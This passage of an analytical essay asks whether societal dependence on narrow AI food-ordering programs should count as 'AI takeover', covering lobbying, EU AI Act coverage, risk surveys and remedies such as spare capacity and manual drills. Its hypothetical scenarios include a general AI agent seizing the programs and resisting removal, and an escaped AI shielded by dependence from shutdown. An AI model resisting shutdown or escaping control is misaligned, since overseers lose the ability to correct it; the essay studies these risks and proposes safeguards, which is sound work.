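People who benefit from a system can lobby regulators on its behalf, even when the system, like a news feed or an oil refinery, has no strategy of its own. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019, and that five oil companies had spent €251 million on lobbying the EU since 2010.

Threats can work too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a 2021 dispute over a proposed Australian law that would make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement. This resembles the threat in version 4, although losing Google's search engine would not have caused starvation, and Australians could have used another one.

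Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Christiano's story. It shows how an arrangement that at first benefits both sides can become very hard to reverse. Individual Māori tribes gained from trading land for guns and tools, and those without guns suffered badly in wars with the others. But the land let more settlers arrive, and once established, the British turned to broken agreements, confiscation and war. By 1872, about a century after the Māori had been the only people there, the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Trade and dependence made this possible, but the Māori then faced a human opponent that could change its methods, and this kept them from regaining their influence.

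A state could also use narrow systems this way. Cameras, message filters and control over food deliveries might let a small group find and punish opponents so reliably that each generation had less chance than the last of removing the group. This case, the third row of the calculation, is the most plausible way for narrow AI to contribute to permanent disempowerment. It would not be disempowerment by AI in the sense that interests Carlsmith or Bales, because people would hold the power. The group's rule might also not last, because rulers grow old, quarrel and choose bad successors, and narrow software can't rule in their place.

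### The case for expecting control to last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will escape the limits other technologies have faced. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal despite their enormous effects. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and their spread through the economy. They expect the later stages to take decades because these depend on how quickly people, organisations and laws can change. When factories first got electric motors, for example, much of the benefit came only after owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

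Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. They expect that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. Companies have commercial reasons to keep systems under control, and governments can require it where companies don't. Methods of control include audits, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. Since nobody can foresee every failure, they want governments to concentrate on resilience, so that societies can absorb failures and recover.

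Version 3 should therefore be rare. Somebody would have to keep using a food system that couldn't respond to new laws, new customers or a bad harvest, even while regulators, voters and competitors complained. Slow adoption would also give people time to notice the problem in one region before the rest of the country bought the same programs.

But slow adoption protects less against dependence than against a sudden takeover. Electricity spread slowly, and people still came to depend on it. Slow change can even hide the loss of skill, because few experts retire in any one year. Institutions can also keep formal control after they have lost it in practice. If the people who check the ordering program have never ordered food themselves, adding more of them won't show whether the country could manage without the program. The argument from institutions works only if institutions keep the ability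 to act, which is in doubt in version 3.

### Interrupted progress and shell games

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the gradual scenarios more directly. It objects that those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues both assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and paying customers. If AI ruined most people's incomes or wrecked the institutions that keep trade going, it might also ruin the industry that was building it.

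The objection matters most for accounts that require AI to learn to do nearly everything. Dependence on existing narrow systems requires no further progress. If every AI company closed tomorrow, the five food programs could keep running, and the country would still need them. An interruption might make matters worse for a while, because fewer engineers would be available to help replace the programs. But the programs would also stop getting updates, which brings back the problem of maintenance.

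*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out well. This is a stronger reply to Kulveit and colleagues than to worries about version 3. A capable adviser could explain what an institution was doing and help people change it, but the ordering program can do neither. Although narrow systems are less able than general ones to turn against us, they are also less able to help us out of a situation we no longer understand.

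Jan Kulveit answered some common objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complains that people often play a shell game with the problem, assuming that the state will step in if the economy no longer needs workers, and that the economy or the culture will keep the state in check if it no longer needs citizens. Each institution looks safe only because another is supposed to rescue it, but all of them may be weakening together.

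The complaint is weaker when only one sector depends on narrow software. If nobody can change the food programs but the universities still train engineers and the army still has drivers, the rest of society can help. The complaint is stronger if the ministry of food plans to use the army's lorries in an emergency and the army has just bought the same route planner the ministry uses.

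## What changes with the definition: laws, forecasts and remedies

Most duties in AI law depend on how capable a model is or what job it does, and hardly any depend on how badly people would cope without it. If a ministry of food discovered that its emergency lorries relied on the same route planner as everyone else's, it would therefore find little in AI law about who had a duty to fix this.

### Which laws reach the food programs

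Suppose the country in the food-supply case belonged to the EU. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. The general-purpose rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025 (the law firm CMS, 2026), bind the developers of those models, so a firm that sells only a program for ordering food has no duties under them. Senate Bill 53 wouldn't cover a similar case in California either, because it binds only developers of frontier models.

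The high-risk category is more promising, since it depends on what a system is for, and a narrow system can qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set three conditions for critical infrastructure:

1. The system must be a "safety component".
2. It must help to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
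3. Its user must be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a separate EU law.

The list in the second condition does not include food. The list is exhaustive, so the five programs fall outside it no matter how many people would starve in a shutdown. The Commission can add uses, but only through a formal amendment called a delegated act.

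Adding food might not be enough, because the draft defines "safety component" narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes software that only makes the infrastructure cheaper or more efficient. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk, but not software that forecasts electricity demand, provided that something else handles the core safety functions. The first of the five food programs forecasts demand for bread, so it might be excluded too.

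This reading fits poorly with the category's purpose. The European Commission explains that the Act covers infrastructure because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic activity. A failed ordering program could do both without damaging any warehouses.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also accepts a wider reading, in which a system can be a safety component simply because its failure would endanger people, even if nobody meant it to have a safety function. The ordering program would qualify under this reading. But the infrastructure chapter says a system counts "only if" it performs one of six listed safety functions, and it's unclear how the two passages fit together. The Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation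 Decoded (2026). That version won't be binding either, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The wider reading also still depends on a failure, whereas in version 3, where people can neither stop the programs nor change their targets, the programs are working as designed.

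The timetable creates another gap. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the infrastructure duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 (McCann FitzGerald).

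An exemption for unchanged software makes sense if the software is the source of the danger, but much less if the danger is dependence, which can grow while the software stays the same. Even if food were on the list, a private distributor that installed the programs in 2026 and never changed them could pass from version 1 to version 3 without acquiring any duties under the infrastructure rules.

Two parts of the draft would suit the food programs better. The European Commission would treat linked AI systems as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting a job among five programs. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which is the closest the draft comes to measuring dependence. But the supplier assesses the system before selling it, when the customer still employs its old staff and the backup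 probably works best.

EU resilience law covers organisations based on the services they provide. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the Commission lists essential services and member states identify the organisations that provide them. The directive's sectors include food distribution, and NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, also covers larger food wholesalers. Neither law's coverage depends on whether a wholesaler uses narrow AI, general AI or no AI.

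| Law | Whom or what it covers | Five narrow food programs | One general-purpose model doing the same jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose rules | Developers of general-purpose models | No | Yes, the model's developer |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Safety components in six kinds of infrastructure | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | No | Only if it is a frontier model |
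| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Organisations that a member state identifies as critical | Yes, if the state identifies the distributor | The same |

Some legal duties therefore apply to this case, but they may not be the right ones. *The Law of Stop* found that existing recovery rules don't require an operator to manage without AI. A distributor might satisfy them with a credible plan to restore its programs in 40 days, even though the country's food would last only 15.

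### How wording changes a forecast

Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on what the question includes. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The second figure should be no higher than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome. It may have been higher because mentioning control made a particular scenario easier to imagine.

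A worldwide and permanent version 3 could count under the first wording. Under the second, that would depend on whether the respondent considered some ordering and delivery programs "advanced AI". The medians don't show how many respondents had anything like version 3 in mind.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) separated the risks much more finely in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

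The experts considered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts made one set of estimates assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

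On the first assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest chance, 21.5%, and the centralisation of power 18%. Assuming precautions, they still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, because they didn't ask about the risks jointly and catastrophes would probably overlap. For 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

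None of the 24 definitions distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. Version 5, where a general agent seizes the programs, fits the item on AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Version 4, where the owner makes threats, fits the centralisation of power. Version 3 has no obvious place. "Overreliance and unsafe use" is mainly about users who trust AI too much. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" includes delegating key decisions to AI, but it mostly describes personal results, such as feeling disempowered or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Another item covers people being unable to identify and correct a system's errors. An expert worried about version 3 could have put it under any of these, so the study gives no number for it.

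One result suggests the method may undercount dependence. Overreliance ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been reacting to risks outside their expertise, or weighing concerns that the severity scale doesn't fully capture. Dependence could easily be one of those concerns, because it does little damage until a system stops working, and the last skilled staff may not retire within five years.

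Estimates depend on the threshold for harm as well as the name of the risk. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe (800 million deaths in one case) produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, far below the Delphi figures. The wording explains only part of this gap, because the respondents also differed. Experts in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

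A clearer survey would ask about a seizure of power and about dependence in separate questions. Someone who gives a 2% chance to a seizure and a 5% chance to irreversible dependence without one would answer 2% if the survey defined takeover narrowly and 7% if it defined it broadly.

### Which remedies fit which version

Most research on preventing takeover is about training AI systems to be aligned and testing them. Neither would do much for a country dependent on programs that already work as configured. Dependence calls for different remedies, such as spare capacity, practice at doing the work by hand, several suppliers, and a right to switch between them.

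| Version | Alignment training and model testing | Spare capacity and manual drills | Varied suppliers | Right to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can replace the programs in time | Little to fix | Keep things that way | Help keep things that way | Helps keep things that way |
| 2. People can't stop them but can change their targets | No | Yes | Yes, if they can fail separately | Yes, if a substitute is ready |
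| 3. People can do neither | No | Yes, they buy time to build a replacement | Yes, if people can still steer the others | Only if somebody can supply a replacement |
| 4. The owner uses them to make threats | No | Yes, they weaken the threat | Yes, rivals can take over some deliveries | Yes, if a rival has room |
| 5. A general agent seizes them and resists removal | Yes, before the seizure | Yes, they reduce the agent's leverage | Perhaps, unless it seizes those too | No, the agent can ignore it |

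Alignment could even make version 4 worse, because programs aligned with their owner will stop deliveries to the capital if the owner tells them to.

The dependence model gives a rough estimate of the spare capacity the country would need. With six days of stocks and 20% of normal deliveries made by hand, its food lasts 15 days, but full recovery takes 40. The country could close the gap by raising its stocks to 16 days, training enough people to make 45% of normal deliveries by hand, or cutting the recovery time to 15 days. A government could compare the cost of these options without settling whether the programs are narrow, or even AI.

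A right to switch providers is easier to grant, but people are more likely to overestimate how much it helps. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to let customers move to a rival. That helps a wholesaler take its sales records elsewhere, but they are of little use if no rival sells working software for food wholesalers, or if the only people who know how to install it are busy with every other wholesaler in the country.

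Version 3 also needs a remedy that none of the columns fully covers. Manual drills test whether people can manage without the programs, but the citizens of version 3 have also lost the ability to change what the programs do. Engineers could practise this separately, for instance by changing one delivery target every month and checking that the lorries follow it. This would cost very little, and a failed attempt would reveal the problem while some of the people who wrote the settings were still available to help.

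Model testing still has one use in the earlier versions, because it could show that a product sold as a route planner runs on a general-purpose model. In that case, a country that thinks it is in version 2 may be closer to version 5.

### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a plan for governments to use when prevention fails. The plan builds on the Safety Report's distinction between cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible, which call for different preparation.

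If recovery would be extremely difficult but possible, people can still respond. They first contain the systems by cutting off resources they need, such as data centres, networks or electricity. They must then remove the threat before reconnecting anything, or the incident will start again. After that they repair the damage. If recovery would be impossible, a response plan is pointless, and all the useful work has to be done beforehand. The aim of that work is to make recovery possible, even if it remains extremely difficult, for example by giving power stations a physical shutdown switch that only people can operate.

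Among the damaging cases, Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents from accidental ones. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate, starting with closer monitoring and isolation. At the extreme, governments would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Accidental incidents call for circuit-breakers, automatic interruptions that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like a stock exchange's trading halt. These work because the incident ends once the systems stop triggering one another.

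Gruetzemacher counts overdependence as accidental, including cases where people have lost survival skills or can't agree to switch the systems off. Classifying version 3 this way is sensible in that nobody is fighting back, but the circuit-breaker is the wrong remedy for it. The five-second halt in the flash crash helped because a market can stop for that long without harm. If a country can't feed itself without its ordering program, interrupting the program for 40 days would cause the famine people wanted to avoid. A circuit-breaker would help only if it switched the country to a substitute that already worked.

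Gruetzemacher offers a better answer in the same framework, which is to prepare societies for the side effects of containment, with food supply as a priority. Decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know that people can survive it.

Dependence on narrow systems also matters in the traditional takeover scenario, because it could protect an AI system that seeks power. Suppose a general-purpose AI system that has nothing to do with food has escaped human control and spread through the country's data centres. The government could stop it by switching them all off for a month, but the food programs run there too. With only 15 days of food, the government might hesitate until it was too late, whereas a tested manual replacement for those programs would let it act that afternoon.

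### The case for each definition

If takeover is defined narrowly, as AI systems seizing power, investigators can test whether a system understands its own position, tries to avoid being switched off, and adapts when people resist. A broader definition also includes dependence, which shows no such signs, because the programs in version 3 behave just as they did in version 1.

Another reason to define takeover narrowly is to avoid false alarms. If the term covered every essential program that nobody could replace within a week, news reports could apply it to ordinary software such as an aging payroll system. People who had often heard the word used this way would be slower to react when an AI agent really did resist removal. The narrow definition also avoids presenting every harm from technology as a new danger from AI. The CrowdStrike update shut down millions of computers without any AI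 being at fault, and calling that a takeover would not help an airline prevent another outage.

The best argument for a broad definition is that harms nobody intends tend to be no institution's responsibility. The AI Act's infrastructure rules leave out food, and the Delphi study's list of risks has no clear place for version 3. A family in a country that can't redirect its food has a serious problem even if no AI system had goals of its own. Solving alignment would not remove the problem because, as Stix and colleagues argue, AI systems might still malfunction occasionally.

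But this is a reason to make somebody responsible for dependence on AI. It doesn't show that they should call it a takeover, and the name might do harm by directing money to the wrong remedy. For example, a minister who heard that AI had taken over the food supply would probably call an alignment researcher before a retired wholesaler who knows how to distribute food without AI.

### Would corporations count too?

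In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, raises a difficulty for arguments about AI risk that also tests these definitions. She sets out the familiar argument that superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for people, and that systems with bad goals could take control of the future. She then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals other than human welfare, can do things far beyond any individual's ability, and seek power. They cause real problems, but we don't generally expect them to end humanity, so the argument proves too much if it works equally well for corporations.

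One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such differences may matter, but says the original argument must then include them, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

The narrow account of takeover can meet this demand, at least in version 5. The agent has no employees who might refuse an order, talk to a journalist or let the army in. It may also be able to copy itself and react faster than any board of directors. This reply makes the argument more specific but doesn't establish its conclusion, because someone still has to show that real AI systems will have these advantages and use them against people.

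The broad definition is harder to defend because it may also cover ordinary institutions. Suppose a vast wholesale company took the place of the five programs in version 3. Its rules are so tangled that no manager can change a delivery route, and it is so essential that no government dares to close it. The citizens would be in much the same position. If version 3 is a takeover, the company has taken over too, and so perhaps have some railways and tax offices. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd but still calls version 3 a takeover needs a reason to treat the software differently.

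The company still has staff who know how to move food, though this difference doesn't justify the word "takeover". If the company collapsed, they could start a new one, and if its rules became unbearable, they could strike or quietly ignore them. When software replaces those people, both the knowledge and the opportunity to refuse disappear. Grace's corporations are easier to control partly because they are made of people, so the parallel is reassuring about today's companies but becomes less so as they automate. This is also why Critch's fully automated companies are more worrying than ordinary ones.

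The parallel does help with version 4, which involves an actual corporation. Governments already have ways to deal with a firm that controls something essential, including competition law, price regulation and public ownership, and none of these requires a theory of machine intelligence.

### Keeping the two apart

One compromise is to reserve "takeover" for AI systems that seize power, while counting dependence as a separate AI risk. Surveys could then include a separate question about dependence. Resilience law could require operators of essential services to demonstrate in an exercise how much service they can deliver without their automated systems, and for how long. The duty would apply to the distributor in version 2 whether it used narrow AI, general AI or older software not considered AI.

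Giving a risk its own name can also make it easier to ignore. The 2026 Safety Report defines passive loss of control but mostly leaves it aside. The same could happen to dependence, which is less exciting than a hostile machine and has no single developer to hold responsible. A separate name helps protect people only if an official is required to measure the risk and has a budget to reduce it.

The electricity objection applies here too, since people depended on machines long before AI. It hardly matters for a list of vulnerable services, which should include the old payroll systems as well. AI deserves a separate mention where a program has taken over decisions that people used to make.

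The two categories would also need a way to move cases from one to the other. An ordering program classed as a dependence today might later become able to resist replacement, so whoever keeps the list of dependencies should check for this after every major update.
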